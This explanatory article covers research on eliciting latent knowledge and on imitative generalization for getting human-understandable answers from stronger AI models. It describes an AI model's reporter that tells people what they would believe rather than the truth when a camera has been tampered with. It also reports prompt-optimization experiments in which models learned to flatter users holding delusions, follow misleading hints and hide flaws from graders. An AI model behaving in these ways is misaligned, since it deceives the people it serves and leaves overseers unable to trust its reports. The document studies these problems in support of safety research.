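# Imitative generalization and other indirect ways of finding human concepts in a stronger AI model

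## Asking a stronger model a question in human terms

Imitative generalization is one of several proposals in AI safety for getting answers, in ordinary human terms, from an AI model that predicts the world better than people do. Such a model may have inferred facts that people want to know but cannot check. It may also represent those facts in a form that matches no human word, which would make it unclear what in the model corresponds to "diamond" or "theft". *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical work on AI safety, gave the problem its usual name and its standard example. "Latent" knowledge is what a model has inferred that does not show in the observations people see.

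### The SmartVault

The example is a building, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. Its sensors and actuators can work together in ways too complicated for a person to operate, so the owner gives control to an AI system. The core of that system is a *predictor*, a model that uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People watch and rate predicted videos, and another model learns to predict their ratings. The system then searches many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video has the highest predicted rating.

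This arrangement lets people judge outcomes when they cannot follow the plans. But a plan they cannot follow might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond whatever happens in the room. The predicted video would look perfect, and the search would rank the plan as highly as one that really kept the diamond safe.

If the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a thief has stolen the real one, however, its computation must reflect the tampering. If people could ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get an answer based on that computation, they could reject the plan without learning how the trick worked.

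More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat them all and because the owner would be in a race against the system that guards the diamond.

They also ask a system to answer only *narrow questions*, which already mean something to people and would have unambiguous answers for someone who knew what had happened. One example is whether a thief took the diamond. A system can answer other questions badly without counting as a failure, such as whether an object that a machine assembled atom by atom is "really" a strawberry.

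### Two ways to answer

People train a *reporter*, a component that uses the predictor's internal state to answer human questions. The obvious training data are easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is blatant, so people can tell exactly what happened from the video and the actions. They reward the reporter for matching their answers and hope it will still answer correctly when the plans get harder.

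Christiano and colleagues test this hope on a simplified predictor that reasons with a *Bayes net*. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop, where an arrow from A to B means that the probabilities for B depend on the value of A. Multiplying the probability of each variable, given the variables that point to it, yields the probability of a complete state of affairs:

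$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_i P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

You can easily draw a random state from such a net by starting at the top and following the arrows down, but reasoning backwards from an observation to its most likely explanation can be very hard.

The predictor's net has variables for the actions, the earlier and later parts of the video, and many other things, from whether the diamond is in the room to the voltage on a wire. The predictor fixes the actions and the earlier footage, infers the other variables, and outputs its prediction of the later footage. People have their own net, with different variables. To answer a question, they watch the whole video, look at the actions, infer the values of their variables, and use the relevant ones.

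Two reporters now fit the training data equally well. The *direct translator* maps what the predictor has worked out onto the variables in the human net and answers from those. The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, works out what a person would believe after seeing them, and gives that as its answer. Write $s$ for the predictor's inferred state, $a$ for the actions and $v(s)$ for the full video that goes with that state. Let $T$ be the translation into human variables, $H$ a person's inference from evidence, and $q$ the step that reads an answer off the human variables. Then:

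$$\text{direct translator: } q(T(s)) \qquad\qquad \text{human simulator: } q(H(a, v(s)))$$

The table gives both answers to the question "Is the diamond on the pedestal?"

| What happens | What the camera shows | Can people label the case correctly? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond present, no tampering | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond gone, no tampering | An empty pedestal | Yes | No | No |
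| Diamond gone, visible tampering | A photograph of the diamond, plainly taped over the lens | Yes | No | No |
| Diamond gone, undetectable tampering | The diamond | No | No | **Yes** |

The two reporters give different answers only in the last row, where people cannot supply a correct label. (If undetectable tampering left the diamond in place, the reporters would agree on this question but disagree if asked about the camera.) Both reporters get a perfect score when trained on the other three rows, so the score does not determine which one training will produce.

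An example with made-up numbers shows how the human simulator gets the last row wrong. Suppose a person thinks there is a 1 percent chance of theft, and that one theft in a thousand involves tampering good enough to leave a convincing picture. Footage of a diamond then rules out nearly every theft, so the person's probability that the diamond is gone falls to about one in 100,000. The human simulator reproduces that calculation and answers that the diamond is there. The predictor's net includes what the actions did to the camera, and may give a probability of theft close to 1.

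### When the labels contain mistakes

The direct translator and the human simulator score equally well when the labels are perfect, but systematic labeling errors favor the human simulator. If people consistently miss a particular camera trick and label those cases "diamond present", the direct translator loses points on every one of them, while the human simulator makes the same mistake and gets full marks. Random errors do much less damage because neither reporter can predict them.

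Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a formal version in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use the term "evaluation simulator" because the grader need not be a person. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the pattern of those mistakes is learnable, then every agent that stays optimal for the training reward under any change in its environment is the evaluation simulator. Another theorem shows that even if the feedback contains no mistakes, a training method that does not favor one equally capable agent over another may still produce the evaluation simulator, as long as the evaluator would make mistakes somewhere outside the training cases.

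The result about mistakes is less final than it sounds, because it concerns agents that are exactly optimal. Real training also leans toward some functions over others for reasons unrelated to the score, and Christiano and colleagues point out that a method which favored the direct translator on perfect labels would keep favoring it with a few bad ones mixed in. If 10,000 examples were enough to train the direct translator, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be tolerable. They suggest several ways to get there:

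- penalize only those answers that a person is confident are wrong;
- train an AI critic to point out how a label might be mistaken;
- track down the few examples with an outsized influence on the reporter, and recheck them or throw them out.

None of this shows that people could reach such error rates on hard material, but it is why Christiano and colleagues treat label errors as the easier problem and spend most of their effort on the tie, which would remain even with perfect labels.

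The distinction between harmless and harmful errors also applies to language models. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* that training can smooth over some flaws in human feedback. But when a simple bad habit, such as agreeing with the user, accounts for much of the reward, training pushes the model to learn it.

### When the concepts do not line up

If the predictor's net had a single variable for "diamond on the pedestal", the direct translator would only have to look it up. The harder case is *ontology mismatch*, where the predictor's variables do not correspond simply to human concepts. An *ontology* is the set of variables and concepts in which a person or a model represents the world. Finding the correct correspondence between two ontologies is called *ontology identification*. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's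 announcement of the 2021 work, described learning this correspondence as the core difficulty.

The direct translator can handle a mild mismatch fairly easily. A person might track the diamond with one variable whose values are "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" and "out of the country". The predictor might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The direct translator searches the points until it finds the diamond, then sets the person's variable to match.

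Christiano and colleagues describe three ways in which the gap could be much wider:

- **Lower-level physics.** People think in terms of solid objects and fluids, and the predictor in terms of atoms. The authors work out a precise case in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Their predictor tracks every cell. Their imagined people see only totals over large blocks of cells, and have learned to talk about objects that drift, flicker or sit still. A direct translator needs the exact cell pattern behind each object, so it gets longer as the patterns get bigger, while the people's own rules about objects grow more slowly.
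- **Unfamiliar higher-level abstractions.** A model might make long-range forecasts from principles about the spread of ideas through a society, without ever representing what any individual wants or believes. Such a model could still predict what individuals will say.
- **Messy mismatches.** The model's internal structure might be neither higher nor lower than human concepts, or might contain little that a person would recognize as a concept at all. Rules of thumb about how to reason could be tangled up with beliefs about the world.

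The physics case gives the clearest examples, but the authors doubt it will happen in practice. They worry most about the messy case, though their evidence for it is thin, as they more or less admit. Researchers who looked inside the large language models of 2021 recognized some of the structure but failed to recognize much of the rest. They would have found the same thing whether the models were reasoning in alien terms or using mostly human concepts that nobody had located yet.

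The choice between the two reporters exists even without a mismatch. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers share the same variables, which rules out a mismatch, and their impossibility results still hold. A mismatch makes translation longer and more complicated, while simulating a person stays about as hard as it was. A regularizer (an extra penalty in training) that favors the less complicated reporter can therefore select the human simulator.

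### Looking for the case that breaks a proposal

Christiano and colleagues use a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a possible world in which it might fail, including how the predictor works internally, and the builder says what a good reporter would do there. The breaker then looks for a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder may object that the scenario contradicts itself or leaves out something important. If the scenario holds up, the strategy has failed and the builder needs a new one.

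In one round, the builder proposes getting labels for cases that would fool an observer by having a person operate the vault, try to trick other people, and then report what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that all is well. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets the case wrong, which looks like progress. The breaker replies with a reporter that still reasons inside the human net but checks all hundred flaws, which is more thorough than any observer. This reporter matches the operator's labels, but it fails when the AI finds an attack that depends on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

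For the breaker's counterexample to count, the predictor must understand the question, the answer must be plainly wrong, and the predictor must have worked out that it is wrong. The scenario need not be likely. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" acknowledges that nobody expects a trained neural network to be a single Bayes net, but argues that a realistic model will probably do something similar in places. It finds no reason to think the added complexity would make honest reporting easier.

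A strategy that fails in the worst case might still work on every model anyone actually builds. Christiano and colleagues accept this, but they worry that a method that works on AI systems of roughly human ability could stop working soon after systems pass that level, with little warning and no time to devise another. Working on paper also lets them discard a bad idea faster than they could by running an experiment. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 percent.

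A proposal must also be *competitive*, meaning that it needs little more computation than training an equally capable model with no safety measures. The version that answers questions must take a similar amount of training to the ordinary model, run in similar time and do the original job about as well. The authors require this because if the safe version is much more expensive, somebody will be tempted to deploy the unsafe one. The requirement rules out some otherwise attractive proposals. For example, people could perhaps do enough science to understand everything the predictor has learned and then label the hard cases themselves, but this wouldn't be competitive if it took far more computation than the predictor did.

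The direct way to find out what "diamond" refers to in the predictor would be to search its internals for variables that track diamonds. The searcher would still have to distinguish a variable for "there is a diamond here" from one for "a person would think there is a diamond here". The indirect proposals start from people instead of the predictor's internals.

Imitative generalization searches for a background model, such as a long text, that people find plausible and can use to predict known data well. People then answer new questions by reasoning from it. Amplified judgment uses as its standard the conclusion a person would reach with help from AI assistants, which might split a question into smaller parts or argue opposite sides of it. The remaining proposal relies on what the stronger model has learned about people, since a system that predicts human behavior well must already represent,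 in its own terms, how people use a word like "diamond".

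## How imitative generalization works

Since the training score does not distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator, which one the network learns depends on its *prior*, its preferences among hypotheses before it has seen any data. This prior follows from the network's design and the details of training, and nobody writes it down. Paul Christiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*, called it "somewhat strange". Training may favor the function with the smallest weights, the one the algorithm finds most easily, or the one that works best under dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network. A person who had learned everything they could from the data would not choose a hypothesis on any of those grounds.

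One consequence is that networks need more data than they should. They can also fit the data but generalize in ways people reject, which Christiano came to see as a safety problem. His companion essay, *Better priors as a safety problem*, gives two reasons, and *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a 2022 commentary from the SERI MATS training program, discusses both. When nobody can check a prediction, the human simulator may well be simpler than a policy of answering accurately. A network might also acquire an unrelated goal that good predictions happen to serve, and stop predicting well once nobody can correct it.

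Both worries depend on an indirect description of the world being simpler than a direct one. Christiano illustrates this with a programming language so clumsy that every character has to appear ten times in a row. Suppose that hypotheses are programs and that longer programs are less probable. With invented numbers, a hypothesis that takes 1,000 characters in an ordinary language takes 10,000 in the clumsy one. But 500 characters might be enough to write an interpreter for the ordinary language, and the program could then draw the remaining 1,000 characters at random in that language. This indirect program takes only 1,500 characters in total, so it is far more probable than the direct one. Similarly, a network with a poor prior might find it easier to learn a reasoner with better assumptions than to learn about the world directly, and people would have no say in that reasoner's goals. Christiano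 considered several ways to work around a bad prior but came to prefer giving the system a good one.

### From hiring a forecaster to writing the notes

The derivation of the method starts with an easy case and makes it harder. Let $D$ be a set of old questions with known answers, such as forecasts from the last few years, and let $D'$ be a set of new questions about the coming years. If both sets are small, you don't need machine learning, because you can hire a forecaster to study $D$ and then answer $D'$. If only $D'$ is large, the forecaster can still do the generalizing from old questions to new ones by answering a random sample of $D'$, and a network can learn to imitate those answers and handle the rest.

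This stops working when $D$ contains billions of examples, because nobody can read it. Christiano proposes giving people a background model, $z$, which in the simplest version is a few pages of notes. The notes might contain methods for extrapolating trends, a few assumptions, and estimates of important quantities. Without reading $D$, a person can judge how plausible the notes are and, assuming they are true, how likely a particular answer to a question would be. A computer can test a great many versions of the notes against all of the data.

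*Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Beth Barnes, 2021), based on work with Christiano at OpenAI, gave the method its present name and its clearest description. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Barnes explained it through a weakness of debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. One debater might claim that, for a certain kind of physics problem, starting from conservation of energy gives the right answer more often than adding up forces. Its only support for this claim is that it has tried many problems. The judge would have to go back through those problems to check the claim, and do so again whenever a similar claim came up. Imitative generalization goes through the data once and produces an object that people can consult afterwards.

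The final network in this scheme imitates human answers, as does the human simulator that the scheme is meant to avoid, but the people it imitates have learned from $z$. In the SmartVault, $z$ might explain that a certain current through the camera's circuit board freezes the picture. It would include this explanation because it helped people predict past footage. Someone who has read it and sees that a plan sends that current will no longer take the footage as proof that the diamond is there. Barnes describes the target as the answer a person would give after learning from all the data that the model learned from.

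### The procedure

Barnes's version trains three networks, all of them to predict human judgments.

1. People look at candidate background models and judge how plausible each one is. A network, $M_{\text{prior}}(z)$, learns to predict the logarithm of that probability, the human prior.
2. People look at a question $x$ from $D$ together with a background model $z$, and judge how probable the answer $y$ would be if $z$ were true. A second network, $M_{\text{train}}(y\mid x,z)$, learns to predict the logarithm of this probability, the human likelihood.
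3. A search looks for the background model with the best total score:

$$z^*=\arg\max_z\Big[\log \text{prior}(z)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log \text{likelihood}(y\mid x,z)\Big]$$

4. As the search moves to new values of $z$, people judge some of those too, and both networks train on the new judgments.
5. People receive $z^*$ and use it to answer a sample of the new questions in $D'$.
6. A third network, $M_{\text{test}}(y\mid x)$, learns to imitate those answers and then answers the rest of $D'$.

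Few people could state the probability of a ten-page document, so Barnes would have them say which of two background models, or two answers, is more likely. A network can learn a score from many such comparisons. Christiano adds that the second network only has to be accurate for background models close to the current one, so it may not be much harder to train than an ordinary predictor.

The second network trains only on what people say when they assume $z$, never on the correct answers. Charlie Steiner, a reader of Christiano's post, asked why the network would not absorb facts about the data itself, leaving little need for $z$. Christiano replied that storing such facts in the network would not help, since it is trained only to predict people who have been given $z$. Whatever the system learns from $D$ therefore has to go into $z$, where people can look at it.

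Nobody knows how to do the search in the third step well. Networks normally learn by gradients, which indicate how a small change to each weight would affect the score, but text has no gradient. Christiano and Barnes both suggest having people propose background models or edit the current one, then training a model to imitate their proposals and using it to guide the search. Christiano lists the search as a threat to competitiveness, because finding $z^*$ might be much harder than fitting an ordinary network to $D$, but he was fairly optimistic that researchers could solve this sort of problem. Barnes called the scheme more of a research proposal than an algorithm, and said on AXRP that she and her collaborators didn't have a version in mind that seemed likely to work.

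A few pages of notes would also limit the quality of the answers. Christiano points out that a person who reads them would do worse than one who had spent years practicing on $D$, let alone a network trained on it. He proposes replacing the unaided person with an amplified human, whose AI assistants can find the relevant parts of a $z$ the size of a library.

### The match with Bayesian updating

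The score in step 3 is Bayes' rule written in logarithms. Suppose a person could hold every candidate $z$ in mind, with a prior probability for each, and could then read all of $D$. The probability of each candidate after reading would be

$$P(z\mid D)\;\propto\;P(z)\prod_{(x,y)\in D}P(y\mid x,z).$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is the quantity the search maximizes. So $z^*$ is the background model the person would find most probable after learning from the whole dataset, even though nobody has read more than one example at a time.

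The product is valid only if, once you know $z$, the answer to one question gives you no further information about the answer to another, so $z$ has to include anything that links the examples. For instance, if one careless worker labeled a thousand of the images, a good background model would have to include this fact, because people who judge the images separately would never notice it.

Picking the single most probable $z$ throws away uncertainty. Christiano did not intend this. His $z$ can express a range of beliefs, such as that the number of people each infected person goes on to infect lies somewhere between 2 and 3. In that case $z$ is a probability distribution over detailed hypotheses $h$, and the prior term becomes a penalty for how far this distribution has moved from what people believed at the start. The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL,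 and the score becomes

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbb{E}_{h\sim z}\big[\log P(y\mid x,h)\big]-\mathrm{KL}(z\,\|\,\text{prior}).$$

The distribution that maximizes this score is exactly the one given by Bayes' rule, as Barnes claims in an appendix. The match is exact only because the formula averages the logarithms over the hypotheses. It would not be exact if people gave each answer a single probability that already accounted for their uncertainty about $h$, which is how Christiano describes their task.

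Suppose a coin lands heads either 90 percent of the time or 10 percent of the time, with both equally likely at first, and it lands heads in 60 of 100 flips. Bayes' rule makes the 90 percent hypothesis all but certain. A search that scores only the overall probability of each flip assigns that hypothesis a probability of about 62 percent, because the mixture then predicts heads 60 percent of the time. This probably matters less than the other obstacles, but it means the wording of the question people are asked affects which $z$ the search selects.

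*Notes on Learning the Prior* favors the simpler reading, arguing that every concrete description of the method has amounted to finding one best background model.

### Keeping each network on familiar ground

Networks do fairly well on new examples drawn at random from their training distribution, but they become less reliable when the distribution changes. The procedure avoids relying on any network to handle such a change. The first two networks judge only the background models that the search is currently considering, and people keep supplying judgments of those models. The third network trains on a random sample of $D'$ and then runs on the rest of $D'$. People generalize from $D$ to $D'$ themselves, consulting $z^*$ as they do so.

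A commenter on Christiano's post wondered whether this only moved the problem to the network that imitates people, since that network still has a strange prior. Christiano replied that you can collect as many human answers on $D'$ as you like. With enough of them, the strange prior matters little, because the network never has to generalize to an unfamiliar kind of question.

Daniel Kokotajlo raised a harder objection. Suppose a network trains on 100,000 human answers, then answers a million questions of the same kind, and gives a catastrophic answer at random once in a million times. It would have about a 90 percent chance of giving none during training, but you would expect one during use. Christiano agreed that the method guarantees only good average quality and that rare failures need another remedy, such as deliberately searching for inputs that cause them. He argued that people are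 worse off without the method, because they lack the knowledge to tell whether an answer is bad even when they see it. He also accepted that an image classifier trained this way would still fall for adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* questions the guarantee itself. Real data do not come from a fixed distribution, and a capable model might learn to track the date or to recognize when nobody can modify it any more. Training such a model to answer as people would doesn't establish why it does so. This objection seems right, because imitative generalization is a way to produce good answers to train on, and using it tells us little about the motives of a model trained on them.

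### Huskies on snow

Barnes's standard example is a dataset of dog photographs in which every husky happens to be standing on snow. A network trained on these photographs may learn that a white lower half means "husky", a rule that fails on a new set of photographs in which some huskies are on grass. The people available to label the new set cannot tell dog breeds apart and have no guidebook.

Here $z$ is the missing guidebook. One candidate contains the dog rule, that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. Another contains the snow rule, that a husky is whatever appears in a picture with a lot of snow. People who follow either rule label the old photographs equally well. But even people who have never heard of huskies would expect a breed's name to depend on the dog, not the background, so they give the dog rule a much higher prior.

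Some invented numbers show how the score adds up. I measure it in *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms, in which a lead of 1 nat means being about 2.7 times as probable. Suppose people give the dog rule a log prior of −20 and the snow rule −50. Suppose also that there are 400 old photographs, and that with either rule people give the correct label a probability of about 90 percent, which costs about 0.1 nats per photograph. The totals are:

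$$\text{dog rule: } -20-40=-60 \qquad\qquad \text{snow rule: } -50-40=-90$$

Both rules fit the data equally well, so the whole 30-nat gap comes from the prior. This gap makes the dog rule about ten trillion times as probable as the other. People who use the dog rule will recognize a husky on grass, and the final network will learn to do the same.

Now suppose that about one photograph in sixty shows a short-haired sled dog standing on snow, and that whoever made the dataset labeled it "husky". People who follow the dog rule give that label a probability of 5 percent, while people who follow the snow rule give it 95 percent. The snow rule therefore scores about 2.9 nats higher than the dog rule on each of these photographs, or roughly 0.05 nats per photograph averaged over the whole dataset.

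| Number of old photographs | Dog rule's lead from the prior | Snow rule's gain from the quirk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30 nats | 10 nats | Dog rule leads by 20 |
| 600 | 30 nats | 30 nats | Tie |
| 1,000 | 30 nats | 50 nats | Snow rule leads by 20 |
| 10,000 | 30 nats | 500 nats | Snow rule leads by 470 |

After 600 photographs, about ten bad labels have canceled prior odds of ten trillion to one, a gap of about 30 nats. If the gap were 60 nats, the two hypotheses would tie at 1,200 photographs. In general, if the prior gap is $\Delta$ and the worse hypothesis gains $g$ per example, it scores higher overall after more than $\Delta/g$ examples. With a billion examples, a gain of 0.00000003 nats per example would close a 30-nat gap.

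So a finite penalty from the human prior can decide between hypotheses that fit the labels equally well, but a hypothesis that fits them consistently better will eventually overcome the penalty. Systematic labeling errors can make a bad background model fit better in this way, just as they favor the human simulator. Barnes told AXRP that mistakes in training data were one reason to want the human prior, but those mistakes also affect the score for $z$.

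A better guidebook could sometimes fix the problem in this example. It might add a note to the dog rule saying that whoever labeled the sled-race photographs called every dog a husky. If the note lowers the guidebook's plausibility by 5 nats and brings the same gain per photograph as the snow rule, this version overtakes the plain dog rule after 100 photographs. The snow rule never catches up, because both gain equally from the labeling error and the new version starts 25 nats ahead. People who had read the note would also know the difference between a husky and a dog that the original labelers would have called a husky, so they could answer correctly if asked about the dog. This works only if the search finds the note and people can describe the error.

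Barnes mentions another hypothesis that would fit the data extremely well, which is to ignore everything else and copy the output of a certain large neural network. People would then be back to trusting a network they do not understand, so the human prior has to penalize this hypothesis heavily. A fixed penalty would not be enough if the network predicted better than every background model people could follow. She hopes that whenever the network contains some structure people could understand, a $z$ that describes it will beat one that is just an instruction to trust the network. Whether this holds depends on what $z$ is made of.

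### A search without the human prior

*Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (Biddulph and colleagues, 2026) describes a process similar to the search for $z$, with language models in place of people. One language model performs a task while its weights stay fixed. A second reads the first model's responses and their rewards, then rewrites the first model's standing instructions. The process repeats and keeps the instructions that earn the most reward. As in imitative generalization, the system records what it learns in text that people can read, but the reward doesn't depend on whether people find that text reasonable.

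The researchers designed three tasks whose rewards a model could exploit:

- multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a hint toward a wrong answer, with a reward for following the hint;
- conversations with users who held false or speculative beliefs, with a reward for agreeing only with those users who had trusted AI advice in the past;
- word puzzles in which the model criticized its own solution and an AI grader read the criticism, so that admitting a flaw could cost it reward.

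The search found the exploits. A large majority of the resulting instructions that made the model cheat often also described the cheating. In the second task, the instructions were to sort users into skeptics and believers and to confirm the believers' suspicions. Models that learned to cheat through ordinary reinforcement learning, which changes the weights, mentioned the cheating less consistently in their written reasoning.

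Another language model then deleted the offending instructions. The reward that the search had been maximizing generally fell, and performance by the standard the researchers cared about rose. The human prior serves roughly the same purpose, but it applies during the search rather than afterward. In the second task, the deleting model missed an instruction to use words such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", which a reader could easily mistake for advice about style but which still tended to make the model endorse users' delusions.

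The experiment suggests that such a search can produce readable text, but it gives less reason to think that readable text can hold everything worth learning, because on two of the three tasks no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. The experiment is also only indirect evidence about Barnes's procedure, since no people used the text to make predictions. A commenter on *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* saw big similarities to imitative generalization but knew of no experiments on imitative generalization itself.

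### Asking for explanations, or opening up a network

Barnes argued that an oracle's explanations need not match the reasoning behind its predictions, even if it is rewarded when a prediction is right and penalized when an explanation sounds fishy. She was replying to a reader who had suggested this training scheme as a possibly simpler alternative. The oracle could identify huskies by the snow and then write a pleasing paragraph about pointed ears. It would get full reward on the old photographs, but you couldn't use the paragraph to predict what it would do with a husky on grass.

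In imitative generalization, people make predictions using the background model $z$. If $z$ describes the ears and they do not distinguish the breeds, people who follow it will mislabel the old photographs and its score will fall. People also use the same text to label the new photographs.

A closer relative is Microscope AI, an idea from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. You train a network, study what it has learned with tools for examining its internals, and then use that knowledge yourself without deploying the network. Barnes describes two safety advantages. Nobody has to deploy anything that resembles an agent, and people can inspect a concept before they rely on it, so they should notice if it generalizes badly.

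Microscope AI and imitative generalization both need to express everything a network knows in a form people can understand. Microscope AI extracts this knowledge from an existing network, whereas imitative generalization searches directly for something people can understand. Imitative generalization also tests whether an interpretation is correct by checking whether people who rely on it get the right answers on the training data. In the AXRP interview, Barnes gives the example of a part of a network that someone has labeled as a detector for pointed ears but that actually tells boats from airplanes. People who relied on that label to sort dogs would make mistakes.

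The distinction between imitative generalization and Microscope AI may not last. About a year after his original post, Christiano wrote in the comments that $z$ would probably have to reflect the structure of the ordinary, unaligned network, because to compete with that network, $z$ has to contain the information in the network's weights. *Notes on Learning the Prior* asks whether imitative generalization would then become a version of Microscope AI.

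## What the background model is made of, and whether people can judge it

Barnes wants $z$ to hold everything a neural network could learn from the same data, while being easy to search for and possible for people to understand. Text is easy to understand but hard to search, whereas a network's weights are easy to adjust by gradients, but people learn little about the subject by reading them. People also have to judge how plausible the whole of $z$ is, which may be harder than using it.

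### Putting everything into words

Christiano defends text as a starting point because, if debate or amplification works at all, text can probably express whatever $z$ needs to contain. But he thinks a text that captured complex beliefs might be many orders of magnitude larger than the network that reasons with it, and gives the example of one trillions of words long. A person reading 250 words a minute without breaks would need about 7,600 years to read one trillion words. If human suggestions guided the search, people would have to propose changes to a document that none of them had read.

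Barnes worries more that some knowledge may be impossible to put into words at a reasonable length. Explaining how to recognize a breed of dog is probably much harder than showing someone a few examples, because people recognize dogs largely by unconscious pattern matching. Diagrams of each breed's features might help. But people are unusually good at vision, and it is much less clear how to help someone follow instructions for predicting how a protein folds.

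### Experiments with knowledge in text form

In the experiments closest to a search for text-form $z$, language models do the reading that people would do in Barnes's procedure. *Explaining Datasets in Words* (Zhong and colleagues, 2024) fits statistical models whose parameters are short descriptions, so a group of articles can be represented by the phrase "discusses COVID" instead of a long list of numbers that somebody has to interpret. To find each phrase, the program temporarily treats it as a list of numbers, improves the numbers using gradients, and then prompts a language model for a description that matches. The paper uses this method to sort chatbot conversations and math problems, among other things. The work tests the search step and suggests a way around the missing gradient. But each parameter is a single phrase, so the work does not test whether anyone can judge a large body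 of connected statements.

GEPA, which Agrawal and colleagues introduced in 2025, searches over longer texts. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* used it to rewrite the instructions. According to *KISS Sorcar* (2026), a paper on an AI coding assistant, GEPA examines a system's intermediate steps as well as its final answers, keeps several sets of instructions with complementary strengths, and sometimes merges two of them. In the original experiments, GEPA outscored GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, by up to 20 percent while using up to 35 times fewer attempts at the task.

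That result is encouraging about how few attempts a search through text might need. It is consistent with the finding that reinforcement learning earned more reward on two of the three tasks with exploitable rewards. GEPA makes a few large changes while reinforcement learning makes many small ones, so GEPA could learn faster from a small number of attempts and still earn less reward in the end.

Biddulph and Carroll partly closed the gap by giving GEPA a teacher, a model trained on the same task with reinforcement learning. They showed the teacher's responses to the model rewriting the instructions, which helped even when they hid the teacher's reasoning. The search for a readable text then works partly by describing what an existing network has learned, which brings it somewhat closer to Microscope AI. This also affects competitiveness, because you would have to train the ordinary network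 before you could start writing $z$.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) tests more directly whether a text can store predictive knowledge taken from data. The researchers used GEPA to write instructions for teams of language-model agents that could request information through a designated query channel. Neither the agents' observations nor GEPA's feedback included the label that marked a case as unsafe. For some of the models, GEPA still wrote rules that predicted what the agents needed to know from features they could see, so they could make successful decisions without the channel. The agents were evaluated on episodes not used in the optimization. Anyone can read the rules, but the study tested them with language models and doesn't show whether a person could do as well with the same text.

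None of these searches includes a human prior. *KISS Sorcar* addresses the risk of cheating with an instruction in capital letters that tells the model building the optimizer not to cheat. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares three ways a system can come to exploit a flawed reward: changes to its weights, selection among several sampled answers, and repeated edits to a text. Researchers can describe part of selection's effect on a model's answers mathematically, but the paper does not assume that the resulting guarantees apply to edited text. Without such guarantees, a search for $z$ would have to rely more on the human prior to prevent cheating.

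### A network with labels attached

Barnes also suggests making $z$ a neural network plus written notes about what its parts do. You could start from a network already trained on the old data, so that it contains useful features, and then adjust the weights and notes together.

In her example, one note identifies neuron 327 as a dog-ear detector, and another identifies the final neuron as the husky detector. Someone who trusts the notes can label a new photograph by running the network. They can also use the intermediate parts to answer other questions, such as whether the dog has a fluffy coat.

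The notes might be false. If every husky in the old photographs stands on snow, a snow detector can be mislabeled "husky detector" and people who rely on that label will still classify those photographs correctly. The true and false labels then have the same likelihood, so only the prior can distinguish them. People judge the prior by looking at how the labeled parts connect. If a part labeled "snow" can make the part labeled "husky" fire without any contribution from ears, tail or coat, people give that combination a low prior because they know it is an implausible way to recognize a breed of dog.

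This check depends on the label "snow" being accurate. In a worse $z$, the snow detector could be labeled "fluffy coat", and its connection to "husky" would look sensible. To catch the error, people would have to look one level down and notice that the detector responds to any large white area near the bottom of the picture. If that level were mislabeled too, they would have to look down another, until they reached either the pixels or a part they had agreed not to inspect.

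Barnes sees an advantage in people being able to use the model without examining every part of it. She imagines a blind person trying to label the photographs. If that person had only text to work from, they would have to calculate where the edges are pixel by pixel, and the instructions would be enormous. They could do the job fairly easily with a network whose circuits detect floppy ears, tails and fluffy coats, even without knowing how any circuit works. The notes on the network could also be much shorter than a text containing everything in its weights.

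People can trust a closed part only as far as they have evidence about what it detects. They can test an ear detector by showing it pictures with and without ears. They can't do the same for a part labeled "tampering that no human would notice", which is the kind of part they would most want in the SmartVault. Barnes leaves open what kind of notes and weights would let people understand a computation well enough to use all the knowledge in it, or to judge whether it is plausible.

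### Whether experts can learn a machine's concepts

Chess provides some evidence that people can use knowledge a network found for itself. Schut and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, studied AlphaZero, a program that mastered the game by playing against itself. They searched its internal activations for concepts, keeping those that seemed new compared with human play and that another network could learn from examples. Each concept came with chess positions that illustrated it. Four top grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then tried new positions, and all four improved.

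This tests whether people can use a machine-made $z$ to answer new questions. The sample was only four people, who were among the best in the world at a game they had studied since childhood. They learned the concepts from examples, without verbal explanations, which supports Barnes's point that $z$ may need to contain more than text.

The study does not test the human prior. Someone had to choose which concepts to teach, and AlphaZero's playing strength was a good reason to take its ideas seriously. In imitative generalization, people would have to judge a concept before seeing how well it fits the data. A concept that is new to experts may well look wrong to them at that stage, so it would have to improve predictions to be included in $z$.

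### Reading a background model too large to read

Because $z$ is so long, Christiano originally proposed letting AI assistants handle most of it. Two systems could debate what to predict about a question, assuming everything in $z$ is true, and each could quote the few passages that helped its case. The person would judge the debate after reading very little of $z$. *Notes on Learning the Prior* compares this to having a few hours to consult Wikipedia before answering each question.

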